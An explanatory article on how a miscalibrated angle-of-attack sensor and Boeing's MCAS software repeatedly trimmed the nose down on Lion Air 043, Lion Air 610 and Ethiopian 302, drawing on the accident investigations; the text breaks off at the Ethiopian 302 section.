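# Automation overriding pilots on a faulty sensor in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents

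## What controls the nose of a 737, and what does its angle-of-attack sensor measure?

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and 346 people died in total. On each flight, a single angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane that measures the direction of the oncoming air, gave a falsely high reading. In response, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly moved the tail surface to push the nose down.

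The 737 MAX is a twin-engine airliner that Boeing designed to handle and feel like its predecessor, the 737 NG. Much of the equipment involved in the accidents therefore came from earlier 737s, including the movable tail, the trim switches and the stall warning. MCAS was a new function added to this equipment. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor first among the safety issues Boeing had to correct before the aircraft could return to service.

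### Angle of attack and stall

A wing makes lift by deflecting the oncoming air downward. The standard formula is L = ½ρV²SC, where ρ is the air density, V the airspeed, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient. That coefficient depends mainly on the angle of attack (AoA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Up to a point, lift increases almost in proportion to this angle. An aircraft needs a higher AoA to support its weight when it slows down, and also in a tight turn, when the wing has to produce more lift than the aircraft weighs.

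A wing stalls when it exceeds a critical AoA, because the air stops following its upper surface and lift drops. A stall has nothing to do with the engines, and it can happen at almost any speed if the pilot pulls back hard enough. Lowering the nose ends the stall by reducing the AoA. It is therefore reasonable to build a system that automatically pushes the nose down when the sensor reads a high AoA, provided the reading is correct.

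AoA is easy to confuse with pitch, the angle between the nose and the horizon. A climbing airliner can point well above the horizon at a small AoA because it is moving in nearly the same direction as its nose points. An aircraft that is sinking with its nose level can have an AoA high enough to bring it close to a stall. Pitch alone is not enough to determine AoA, so the aircraft needs a sensor in the airflow.

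### The vane and its two resolvers

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the Lion Air crash, describes an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the 737 MAX's forward fuselage. A vane outside the skin swings to line up with the local airflow, like a weathercock, and turns a shaft. Two resolvers, electrical devices that convert rotation into a signal, independently measure the shaft's position.

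One resolver feeds the stall management computer (the Stall Management Yaw Damper), which runs the stall warning. The other feeds the air data unit (the Air Data Inertial Reference Unit), which calculates airspeed and altitude and passes the AoA to a flight control computer. The left vane supplies the left-hand computers and the right vane supplies the right-hand ones.

Two resolvers give some protection against an electrical fault in one of them, but not against a fault in the vane they share. If the vane is bent, both resolvers measure its position accurately but give the same wrong angle of attack.

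The automatic checks had the same gap. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, lists the conditions under which the air data unit declares the AoA signal failed:

- the resolver's output is zero volts;
- the combined amplitude of the signal is out of range;
- the calculated angle lies beyond the mechanical stops of the vane.

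The air data unit also declares a failure if the sensor's supply voltage is faulty. These tests check whether the signal is electrically sound and physically possible, so a reading 20 degrees too high can pass all of them. If the heater that keeps ice off the vane fails, a caution light comes on, but the unit keeps sending its values without marking them as failed.

The FAA distinguishes between "detected failed" data, which the air data unit marks as invalid, and "valid erroneous" data, which are wrong but which the unit transmits as good. A broken wire typically produces detected failed data, while a bird strike, damage on the ground or a bad calibration can produce valid erroneous data. The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was already miscalibrated when it left a repair shop. Routine maintenance was unlikely to catch such a fault later because Boeing scheduled none for these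 sensors. KNKT found that mechanics worked on them only after a fault message or an observed malfunction.

### Elevator and stabilizer

A 737's nose rises or falls depending on how air pushes on the horizontal surfaces of its tail, and the plane has two ways to change that push.

The elevators are hinged panels along the rear edge of the tail. When the pilot pulls the control column back, they tilt upward, the air pushes the tail down, and the nose comes up. The response is quick and lasts only as long as the pilot keeps pulling.

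The stabilizer is the much larger surface to which the elevators are hinged. The whole surface pivots slowly and holds its position when it stops. Its angle determines the pitch the aircraft holds when the pilots apply no force to the column. Adjusting that angle is called trimming. In normal flight, pilots use the column to change the aircraft's path, then trim until they no longer have to push or pull. Before takeoff, they set the stabilizer to suit the aircraft's center of gravity.

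According to KNKT, the front edge of the stabilizer can tilt 4.2 degrees up and 12.9 degrees down, a total of 17.1 degrees. An indicator between the pilots shows its position on a scale of about 17 units, one per degree. Zero is full nose-down trim, with the front edge as high as it goes, so the air lifts the tail and the nose drops. Higher numbers mean more nose-up trim. At about 4 units, the stabilizer is parallel to the centerline of the aircraft.

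A badly trimmed stabilizer can overpower the elevator. The lift of the tail is approximately T = ½ρV²S(aα + bδ), where S is the area of the tail, α the angle at which the stabilizer meets the air, δ the deflection of the elevator, and a and b are constants of the design. If the stabilizer turns by one degree, the elevator has to move a/b degrees the other way to keep T the same. Because the elevator is only the rear portion of the surface, b is smaller than a, so each degree of mistrim uses up more than a degree of the elevator's limited travel. Past a certain mistrim, a pilot cannot keep the nose up even with the column all the way back. The FAA concluded that several successive MCAS commands could leave the stabilizer so far out of trim that the crew could not counter it with the elevator alone.

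The ratio a/b does not depend on airspeed, but the forces grow with the square of speed, so a given tail setting produces about twice the load at 340 knots as at 240. The pilot does not feel that load directly. The elevator feel computer adjusts the resistance of the column to match the speed, using air pressure from two probes on the fin and the position of the stabilizer. The faster the aircraft flies, the harder the pilot has to pull for the same movement of the elevator. When the stabilizer is mistrimmed nose-down, the nose drops and the aircraft gains speed, so the pull needed to stop the descent becomes heavier.

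The quickest way to correct a mistrimmed stabilizer is to move it back, and to do that the crew has to know what is moving it.

### Moving and stopping the stabilizer

A single electric motor moves the stabilizer, faster when the wing flaps are extended than when they are retracted. Pilots normally control the motor with thumb switches on their control wheels. Pressing the switches disconnects the autopilot and overrides any automatic trim command, so they are also the pilots' first defense against unwanted automatic trim.

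Automatic trim uses the same motor through a separate circuit. The autopilot trims the stabilizer while it is engaged, and the Speed Trim System moves it automatically while the pilot flies by hand. This system, which the NG also had, trims nose-down when the aircraft slows and nose-up when it accelerates, to bring the aircraft back toward the speed the pilot had set. It operates most often during takeoff, climb and go-around (an abandoned landing). MCAS is part of the Speed Trim System.

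Two large trim wheels, one on each side of the stand between the pilots, turn whenever the stabilizer moves. Pilots can see them turn, but this motion alone does not indicate a fault, because the Speed Trim System also turns them during normal flights. Pilots can also move the stabilizer without the motor by turning the wheels by hand, which takes strength because they are working against the air load on the tail. After the accidents, the FAA required Boeing to analyze and test how much force this takes.

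The crew can cut power to the motor by moving either of the two cutout switches, just behind the thrust levers, to CUTOUT. This stops any automatic trim, including a faulty command, but it also disables the thumb switches. The stabilizer then stays where it is until the crew moves it with the hand-turned wheels.

The last safeguard, the column cutout, is automatic and present on every 737 model. Switches under the control columns interrupt electric trim that opposes the pilot's pull or push. A pilot who feels the nose drop and pulls back therefore stops the stabilizer from trimming further nose-down, even without knowing the cause. On the MAX, Boeing modified this function so that MCAS could trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back.

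### How one false angle produces several alerts

The first signs of a false AoA reading appear in the stall warning and the flight instruments, and they look like separate failures. The crew does not see a message about the tail.

The most insistent warning is the stick shaker, a motor with an off-center weight that vibrates the control column when the wing is close to a stall. Boeing fitted one to each column because the natural buffet that usually precedes a stall comes too late to be useful in some configurations. The left stall management computer triggers the captain's shaker using the left vane, and the right computer triggers the first officer's using the right vane. A mechanical link joins the columns, so both pilots can feel either motor. Fortune (2018) reported from the flight data that on the Lion Air accident flight, the captain's sensor read more than 20 degrees higher than the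 first officer's, and only the captain's shaker was active. The stall management computers also use AoA to calculate the speed at which the shaker will start, which appears as a red and black band on the airspeed display. A false AoA reading therefore also gives the pilots a wrong indication of how much margin they have left.

A false AoA reading also makes the displayed airspeed and altitude wrong, though the connection is less obvious. A forward-facing tube, the pitot probe, measures the total pressure of the oncoming air. Flush openings in the fuselage, the static ports, are meant to measure the pressure of the undisturbed air. The difference between the two pressures gives airspeed, and the static pressure alone gives altitude. But the aircraft's body distorts the flow around the static ports by an amount that varies with AoA. The air data unit corrects for this, and EAIB lists AoA as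 a direct input. If the angle is false, the correction turns a good pressure reading into a bad one, causing errors in the Mach number, airspeed and altitude on that pilot's display.

The other pilot's display, which depends on the other vane, stays correct. The display computers compare the two sides. If the airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots for more than 5 seconds, the message IAS DISAGREE (for indicated airspeed) appears, and if the altitudes differ by more than 200 feet for the same time, ALT DISAGREE appears. Both messages appear on both displays, and neither identifies the faulty side. If the air data unit had detected the failure and marked its airspeed and altitude invalid, an amber flag would have replaced the false numbers. When erroneous data count as valid, the pilots see plausible figures that they have to judge for themselves. They can compare these figures with the standby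 instruments, which take their pressure from a separate probe and separate static ports.

At high AoA, the feel system changes the force on the control column. If it does so continuously for more than 30 seconds, the FEEL DIFF PRESS light on the overhead panel also comes on, along with the master caution. The autopilot, flight director (the steering guidance on the pilots' displays) and autothrottle also depend on airspeed or altitude, and EAIB lists them among the systems that a wrong AoA reading can disturb.

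The AOA DISAGREE message, which appears when the two vanes differ by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, would have pointed to the common source of the alerts. Boeing had meant it to be standard on every MAX, but the delivered software activated it only on aircraft with an optional AoA gauge. About 20 percent of airlines had bought the gauge, according to the figure Boeing gave KNKT, but Lion Air had not. The message might not have saved the flight, since Boeing regarded it as supplementary information and its checklist for the message required no action from the crew, but it would have given pilots and mechanics a better place to start. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft on the evening before the accident logged the airspeed, altitude and feel alerts. The engineer in Jakarta flushed the left-hand pressure-sensing equipment and cleaned a connector on the feel computer, neither of which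 involved the AoA sensor.

MCAS received its AoA from the air data unit that was also distorting the airspeed and altitude. It operated only with the flaps retracted, whereas the stick shaker works from the moment the aircraft leaves the ground. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* summarizes the order of events that Ethiopia's investigators found, which is consistent with this design. The false data set off a series of alerts and warnings, and only later the nose-down trim. The pilots were already dealing with an apparent stall and unreliable instruments when the stabilizer began to move.

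## Why did Boeing add MCAS, and how did it decide to push the nose down?

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's new engines made the control column too light at high angles of attack. In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320, the company chose to put new engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The *Final Committee Report* of the US House Transportation Committee's investigation traces the difficulty of fitting them to the height of the 737. Boeing designed the aircraft to sit low in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The engines on the 737 NG cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with 29 inches on the Boeing 757, so larger ones would not fit in the same position. Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher up.

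### A column that became lighter

The engines' new position changed how the aircraft pitched near a stall. Bergstra and Burgess (2020), in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, quote an explanation by Chris Brady, who runs a technical website about the 737. At high AoA, air swirling off the large nacelles (the engine housings) produces extra lift. This lift acts ahead of the aircraft's center of gravity, so it raises the nose. If the extra lift is ΔL and it acts a distance x ahead, the nose-up moment is xΔL.

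The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of recommendations from the US accident investigation agency, similarly reports that Boeing's testing and analysis found a nose-up moment at high AoA and mid-range Mach numbers (speeds as a fraction of the speed of sound). The House Committee also mentions engine thrust, which pitches the nose up further when the pilot adds power. But that happens on any airliner with engines mounted below the wing, so the nacelle lift better explains what was different about the MAX.

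In a stable aircraft, a higher AoA creates a restoring moment that pushes the nose back down, so the pilot has to keep pulling to hold the higher angle. The nacelle lift cancels part of that moment, so each further degree of AoA takes less additional pull. The effect appeared in the wind-up turn, a certification maneuver in which the pilot steadily tightens a turn at high speed. As pilots pulled back, the column's resistance decreased. Pilots use that resistance to judge how hard they are maneuvering, and if it drops they may pull further than they intended and bring the aircraft closer to a stall.

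US certification rules do not allow this. Section 25.203(a) prohibits abnormal nose-up pitching and requires that the pilot have to keep pulling back on the column up to and through the stall. Section 25.143(g) covers how column force changes with load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, expressed in g. The force must not increase so little per g that the pilot is in danger of over-controlling the aircraft.

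Boeing first tried to solve the problem by changing the shape of the wing. Its engineers considered vortex generators, small metal vanes that keep the airflow attached, and revised other devices on the wing's leading edge. None of this was enough, so Boeing added MCAS, a software function that moved the stabilizer nose-down as the AoA rose. The pilot then needed more elevator to hold the same angle, and so had to pull harder on the column. MCAS was meant to create this extra force. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of international regulators that examined the MAX's certification, wrote that MCAS used the stabilizer "to change the column force feel, not trim the aircraft."

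### Was MCAS an anti-stall system?

Many press reports called MCAS an anti-stall system, a description Boeing and the FAA rejected. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said MCAS gave the aircraft the handling qualities pilots preferred. His description fits the original version, which Boeing designed for high-speed turns.

It fits the later version less well. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in March 2016, and KNKT says the aim was to improve "stall characteristics and identification" with the wings level and the flaps up. Identification means the aircraft gives the pilot an unmistakable sign of a stall, such as a dropping nose. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered that MCAS could count as a stall identification or stall protection system, depending on how the MAX behaved without it. After flight tests with MCAS disabled, officials at the FAA and its European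 counterpart suggested that the aircraft might have met the standards without it.

Bergstra and Burgess argue that the label determines how the software should use two sensors. If MCAS is meant to prevent stalls, a missed activation is dangerous, and the software should act when either vane shows a high AoA. If it only improves the feel of the column, a false activation is the greater danger, and the software should act only when both vanes agree.

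If each vane independently reads falsely high with probability p on a given flight, a system that acts on either vane activates falsely with a probability of about 2p, while one that requires both to agree does so with probability p². If p is one in 100,000, these probabilities are one in 50,000 and one in 10 billion. The drawback of requiring agreement is that a single vane reading falsely low can prevent a needed activation.

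Bergstra and Burgess worked from public information, without access to Boeing's design process. They thought it very plausible that MCAS was not an anti-stall system, mainly because Boeing kept saying it wasn't. But Boeing's description is a strong argument for requiring the two angle-of-attack vanes to agree before MCAS activated, because a missed activation would only have left the pilot with a lighter control column in an unusual maneuver. On the MAX as delivered, MCAS used one vane at a time.

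### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The House Transportation Committee found that the first version of MCAS could operate only when both the load factor and the AoA exceeded set thresholds, and that it could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. After test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near stalls at lower speeds, the program's leaders approved a redesign on March 30, 2016, about a year before certification. KNKT gives the new maximum as 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers, decreasing to 0.65 degrees at high ones.

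After this change, MCAS could no longer require a high load factor to activate. A wing reaches its critical AoA at a load factor of approximately n = (V/Vs)², where V is the airspeed and Vs is the stall speed in level flight. At one and a half times the stall speed, n is 2.25, so the pilot has to pull more than 2 g to reach the stall. In a slow approach to a stall with the wings level, n is close to 1, as it is in normal cruise. A threshold high enough to exclude normal flight would also have excluded these slow approaches, which Boeing now wanted MCAS to cover.

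KNKT lists the delivered version's inputs as whether the aircraft was in the air, flap position, AoA, pitch rate, true airspeed and Mach number. The change removed load factor, which did not depend on the vane. With the new logic, a bent vane alone could trigger MCAS in steady level flight. The original logic would have prevented this because the load factor would have been too low.

The stabilizer had to move further at low speed to have the same effect, because the force on the tail grows with the square of airspeed. Increasing the movement from 0.65 to 2.5 degrees, a factor of 3.8, produces the same change in tail force at roughly half the speed.

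However, the limit depended on Mach number, which is a poor guide to air load when altitude varies. At Mach 0.5 near sea level, an aircraft is flying at about 330 knots, and the pressure of the oncoming air is about 1.7 times what it is at Mach 0.78 and 35,000 feet. An aircraft flying fast soon after takeoff can therefore have a modest Mach number but a heavy load on its tail, so the larger movements meant for slow flight can produce very large forces.

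### The activation logic

KNKT and the NTSB describe the software as Boeing originally delivered it. Their accounts give the following sequence:

1. The flight control computer checks that the aircraft is in the air, the autopilot is off and the flaps are fully retracted.
2. It reads the AoA from one vane and compares it with a threshold that varies with Mach number.
3. If the AoA is above the threshold, the computer calculates a nose-down movement from the AoA and Mach number, up to the limit, and drives the stabilizer by that amount.
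4. If the AoA then falls below a reset threshold, the computer moves the stabilizer back to where it started and resets MCAS.
5. If a pilot presses the trim switches at any time, the automatic movement stops and the stabilizer follows the pilot's command.
6. After the pilot releases the switches, the computer waits five seconds. If the AoA is still above the threshold, it returns to step 3 and issues a new command.

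When the AoA really is high, the process normally ends at step 4. The nose comes down, the AoA decreases and the computer removes the trim it added. If a vane reads 20 degrees too high, its reading can stay above the threshold even after the nose has dropped, so the computer never reaches step 4.

The cycle then repeats through steps 5 and 6, restarted by the pilots' own trimming. With a constant false reading, MCAS would have commanded the nose down only once if the crew had never touched the trim switches. But pilots normally use the switches when the column becomes heavy, and doing so reset MCAS, which then commanded the nose down again. The flight data that the NTSB reviewed show this pattern on both accident flights, with a new nose-down movement about five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming.

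Boeing based the reset on an assumption about how pilots would respond. KNKT describes it as the expectation that crews would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim. If the stabilizer starts at s₀ units on the trim scale, and MCAS moves it down by d each time and the pilot moves it up by u, its position after n cycles is:

sₙ = s₀ − n(d − u)

The error accumulates if u is even slightly smaller than d. Boeing relied on the view that holds when u equals d, where the stabilizer returns to its starting position every time and the twentieth activation is no worse than the first. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, which the House Transportation Committee obtained, the company said its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation during development and judged it "no worse than single unintended MCAS activation."

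Pilots could reasonably be expected to undo only part of an MCAS command. They trim by feel, and a pilot who is also dealing with a stall warning may release the switch once the column is manageable. According to KNKT, MCAS ran the trim motor at the high rate, but the pilots' switches ran it at the low rate unless the flaps were extended. With the flaps retracted, a pilot therefore had to hold the switch for longer than a full MCAS command had lasted to undo it.

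### How quickly the stabilizer could reach its limit

For example, suppose the stabilizer starts at 5 units on a scale where zero is the nose-down stop. Suppose also that the false reading persists and each activation moves the stabilizer by the full 2.5 degrees, or 2.5 units.

Suppose first that the pilots only tap the trim switches, which resets MCAS but hardly moves the stabilizer. The first activation moves the stabilizer from 5 units to 2.5, and the second moves it to the stop at zero. The NTSB reports that the first automatic inputs on the accident flights lasted 10 and 9 seconds. At that rate, two activations and the five-second wait between them take about 25 seconds. From 6 units, the stabilizer would reach the stop during the third activation. With the original limit of 0.6 degrees, reaching the stop from 5 units would have taken nine activations.

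The pilots can become unable to hold the nose up well before the stabilizer reaches the stop. The House Committee cites a simulator test from the Lion Air investigation in which two MCAS activations with no pilot response made the column too heavy to move.

Now suppose that the pilots respond every time, but recover only 2 of the 2.5 units:

| Activation | Position after MCAS moves it down 2.5 units | Position after the pilot trims up 2 units |
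|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.0 |

These pilots undo 80 percent of each command, and the stabilizer still reaches the stop on the sixth activation. It then moves back and forth between zero and 2 units. The deterioration is also hard to notice, because each response brings relief and leaves the stabilizer only half a unit further nose-down than the previous one did.

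Boeing's engineers had come across this possibility after a test pilot flying a low-speed maneuver on June 13, 2016, found that MCAS was countering his attempts to trim. When one engineer asked whether this was a safety or certification issue, a colleague replied that he did not think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim." At a review meeting on June 22, the participants decided to raise the AoA threshold so that MCAS would not activate in that maneuver. The AoA reading in the test pilot's case was correct, however. A false vane reading far above the new threshold could still activate MCAS, and the software could still issue repeated commands.

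### One vane at a time

Both flight control computers contained the MCAS software, but only the one designated as master for that flight could activate it. The master used the angle-of-attack (AoA) vane on its own side. The NTSB writes that MCAS responded to the AoA "as measured by either AOA sensor," but KNKT's more detailed description shows that MCAS used only one sensor on each flight.

The left computer became master whenever the aircraft was powered up, and the role then alternated from flight to flight. This did not provide redundancy, because the software never compared the two vanes' readings. The alternation only determined which vane could cause a false activation. If the faulty vane was on the non-master side, the crew would still get the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts, but MCAS would not move the stabilizer. If the left vane was faulty, powering the aircraft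 down between flights would make MCAS use that vane again on the next flight.

Engineers asked about this weakness during development. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single AoA sensor or whether the software performed some check. In June 2016, another engineer asked what would happen if the AoA or Mach number was faulty, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. It could do so only if the air data unit had marked the reading as failed, so a wrong but plausible reading would not shut it down.

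Participants in the June 22 meeting considered a false high reading. According to minutes reproduced by the House Transportation Committee, they concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to the failure and that MCAS was "small in comparison." They saw no need for a redesign. But those other reactions made the pilots' task harder, and Boeing had by then approved the increase to 2.5 degrees. In its hazard assessment, Boeing had not rated a false activation as severe enough to require a second sensor.

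Designers had to expect damaged or faulty AoA sensors in a large fleet. The Committee cites Bloomberg's count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which jetways, other ground equipment or birds damaged AoA sensors on US aircraft. CNN, using FAA data, found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. These counts don't give a failure rate because they don't include the number of flights.

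The MAX's display system could already compare the two vanes, and was meant to do so for the AOA DISAGREE message. Boeing had introduced this message on the 737 NG in 2006 at customers' request, but the MAX's software wrongly tied it to the optional AoA gauge. KNKT reports that Boeing discovered the error in 2017, within several months of the first deliveries. The company decided that the missing message did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for a software update in the third quarter of 2020. After the Lion Air accident, an internal review board reached the same conclusion about safety, but Boeing brought the correction forward.

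A working message would not have stopped the stabilizer, because it was only a display and MCAS did not use the comparison that triggered it. A warning light that Boeing considered in 2012 and later dropped would not have stopped it either. The light was meant to show that MCAS had failed to activate, but on the accident flights MCAS activated when it should not have.

### Why pulling back did not stop it

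The column cutout normally stops nose-down trim when the pilot pulls back. In a wind-up turn, however, MCAS has to trim nose-down while the pilot is pulling back, to make the column harder to pull. The normal cutout would have blocked MCAS just when Boeing wanted it to act.

Boeing therefore changed the switching module under the first officer's column. While MCAS was active, the module disabled the switch that responds to a pull on the column, and it restored the switch afterward. Pulling back could still stop other unwanted nose-down trim, but not trim commanded by MCAS.

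The change removed the safeguard that required pilots to understand the least about the fault. Boeing required that MCAS not have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and not interfere with recovery from a dive. The House Transportation Committee concluded that the design violated both requirements on the accident flights.

Boeing had already built a more restrained version for the KC-46, a US Air Force refueling tanker based on the 767. The tanker needed MCAS because its balance changes as it moves and offloads fuel. The Committee identifies several differences from the MAX:

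| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as delivered |
|---|---|---|
| AoA sensors feeding MCAS | At least two | One at a time |
| Stabilizer movement | Once per activation, with limited power | Repeated, up to 2.5 degrees each time |
| Effect of pulling back on the column | Deactivates MCAS | Does not stop nose-down trim |

The Committee does not explain how the tanker's software combines its sensor readings, so the table alone does not show that the software compares them. Boeing could not simply have copied the tanker's response to the column, because the MAX version had to work while the pilot was pulling. But Boeing could have used both vanes already on the aircraft and limited how far repeated commands could move the stabilizer, while still making the column heavier in a wind-up turn.

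## What happened on the three flights where the sensor was wrong?

On all three flights, the left angle-of-attack vane read too high, and MCAS began pushing the nose down once the flaps were up. The crew of Lion Air 043 cut power to the trim motor and landed in Jakarta on the night of October 28, 2018. The same aircraft took off the next morning as Lion Air 610. Its captain countered more than 20 MCAS commands before handing control to the first officer, and the aircraft hit the sea about a minute later. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian 302 also cut power to the motor but restored it two and a half minutes later, and MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

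### How Lion Air came to fit a miscalibrated sensor

The sensor that gave MCAS false readings on the Lion Air flights had replaced one with a different fault. On an October 26 flight from Tianjin to Manado, amber flags replaced the speed and altitude figures on the captain's display. The flags returned on three of the next five flights. According to KNKT, engineers in Manado and Denpasar ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and erased the stored fault messages. In Manado the troubleshooting procedure also called for a wiring check, but the engineer skipped it because it was raining and there was a risk of lightning. When the crew asked him to do more about the recurring fault, he suggested that Denpasar would be a better place to fix it.

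On October 28 an engineer in Denpasar decided to replace the left angle-of-attack sensor. Tests after the accident showed that one of the old sensor's two resolvers had a break in its wiring and worked only above about 60°C. This fault was fairly benign because the air data unit detected it and the captain did not see false figures, whereas the new sensor's error went undetected.

Malindo Air had removed the new sensor from a Boeing 737-900ER in August 2017 after flags appeared on the first officer's display. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, found that the vane had eroded, replaced it and calibrated the sensor. The shop recorded the required tests as satisfactory and returned the sensor to service that November. The sensor then spent most of a year in storage.

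The sensor read about 21 degrees too high when Lion Air fitted it. Bellamy (2019) quotes a passage from the Indonesian report that attributes the error to "misaligned resolvers." Both resolvers must have been misaligned, since the stick shaker and MCAS used different ones and both reacted to the false angle. Searchers never identified any part of the sensor in the wreckage, so the evidence for a calibration error comes from the repair history and from the flight data, in which the error stayed constant.

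The engineer in Denpasar had one more chance to catch the error. The maintenance manual recommended checking a new sensor with a special test fixture, which the station did not have. As an alternative, it allowed the engineer to move the vane fully up, to the center and fully down, and check the stall management computer's reading at each position. A constant error of 21 degrees should affect all three readings.

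The engineer did not record the readings. He later gave investigators photographs that he said showed the captain's display after the replacement and the stall management computer during the test. The clock in the first showed a time before the spare part had arrived, and KNKT established that the second came from another aircraft. There is therefore no reliable evidence of what the test showed, or that he did it correctly.

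### Lion Air 043: the crew cuts the power

The aircraft left Denpasar for Jakarta that evening. The captain's stick shaker ran throughout the flight, the airspeed and altitude disagreement messages appeared, and the FEEL DIFF PRESS light came on. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down.

The captain stopped the automatic trim by moving the cutout switches to CUTOUT, which left the crew to trim with the hand-turned wheels. With a third pilot in the cockpit, one person could watch the instruments and trim wheels without having to fly or work the radio. They continued to Jakarta with the stick shaker still running and landed at 22:56 local time.

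The crew's entry in the maintenance log mentioned the airspeed and altitude messages and the feel light, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. If the crew had reported that the stick shaker ran on one side for the whole flight, the engineer would have had a reason to suspect the stall warning system and the vane that feeds it. The next crew would have known that the stabilizer had moved without the pilots' command, and what had stopped it, if the entry had included the use of the cutout switches.

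KNKT concluded that only the maintenance procedure for the AOA DISAGREE message could have fixed the problems the crew reported. That message was inactive on this aircraft, so nothing in the log pointed the Jakarta engineer directly to the procedure. He instead followed the procedures for the altitude message and the feel light. He cleaned the equipment, and it then passed its tests. He released the aircraft at 02:30 with the miscalibrated sensor still in place.

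The cockpit voice recorder captured the next crew's briefing before departure, which covered a radio direction finder that was out of service, the taxi route and the good weather. KNKT heard no discussion of the problems logged the night before.

### Lion Air 610: from takeoff to the first activation

Flight 610 began its takeoff from Jakarta at 06:20 local time on October 29, with 189 people on board and the captain flying. The readings from the two vanes already differed by 21 degrees when the aircraft reached 80 knots. The captain's flight director showed a target of 1 degree nose down, while the first officer's showed 13 degrees nose up.

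The captain's stick shaker started as the nosewheel left the runway. Within nine seconds the first officer reported an airspeed disagreement, with 164 knots on the captain's side and 173 on his own. Half a minute later he reported an altitude disagreement too. He asked the controller what altitude the radar showed, and the controller said 900 feet. The captain's display showed 790 feet and the first officer's showed 1,040. The first officer told the controller they had a "flight control problem," although MCAS had not yet moved the stabilizer.

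The flaps finished retracting at 06:22:33. Automatic trim immediately ran nose-down for about 10 seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. The aircraft lost about 600 feet, descending at up to 3,570 feet per minute. The captain asked for the flaps to be returned to their first setting and trimmed nose-up for five seconds.

Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, though nothing in KNKT's timeline indicates that the pilots knew this. For nearly three minutes they had to deal only with the false warnings and some brief automatic trim inputs. The first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist and at first could not find it. At 06:24:52 the flaps began to retract again, and the voice recorder captured no discussion of it. They were fully up at 06:25:27, and MCAS started again in the same second.

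### Twenty-one commands against the captain

MCAS commanded nose-down trim 21 times between then and 06:30:38, about once every 15 seconds. Each time, the captain used his thumb switches to trim nose-up, usually cutting the command short. After he did so, the stabilizer was between 4.5 and 6.3 units, not far below the 6.6 units set for takeoff.

The input lengths KNKT gives add up to about 96 seconds of MCAS trim in this period and about 120 seconds of nose-up trim by the captain. EAIB gives the speed of MCAS trim as 0.27 degrees per second. The pilots' switches were slower. On the Ethiopian flight, nine seconds of nose-up trim moved the stabilizer 1.9 units, or about 0.21 degrees per second. At these rates, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down by about 26 units in total, one and a half times its entire range, and the captain moved it back by about the same amount. These figures are approximate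 because KNKT rounds the inputs to whole seconds.

The captain was therefore almost canceling out MCAS, and he had to keep doing so as long as the flaps were up and the motor had power. Meanwhile, the first officer read through the airspeed checklist, and controllers gave the crew seven new headings in about five minutes. At 06:28 the captain had a flight attendant call to the cockpit an airline engineer who was traveling as a passenger. He asked someone to "look what happened."

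### The last minute of Lion Air 610

At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed nose-up for three seconds and confirmed that he had control. The stabilizer was then at 5.4 units. MCAS issued five more commands:

| Time | MCAS nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Stabilizer position | Pull on the first officer's column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
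| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units, then 3.5 | Not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 2.9 units, then 3.4 | 65 pounds |
| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units, unchanged by his trim | 82 pounds |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units after the MCAS command | 93 pounds |
| 06:31:53 | Until the recording ended | None recorded | Not given | Not given |

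In the first four rows, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. His inputs were too short to undo each MCAS command, so the nose-down trim accumulated until the stabilizer was within a third of a unit of its nose-down stop.

The first officer was pulling steadily harder on the control column while this happened. At 06:31:33 he told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain had been telling the controller that he could not determine their altitude because the instruments disagreed, and asking for 3,000 feet of clear airspace above and below. When the first officer repeated his warning, the captain replied that it was okay. Ten seconds later the aircraft was at about 3,500 feet and descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The flight data recording ended at 06:31:54.

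### Ethiopian 302: a false angle after liftoff

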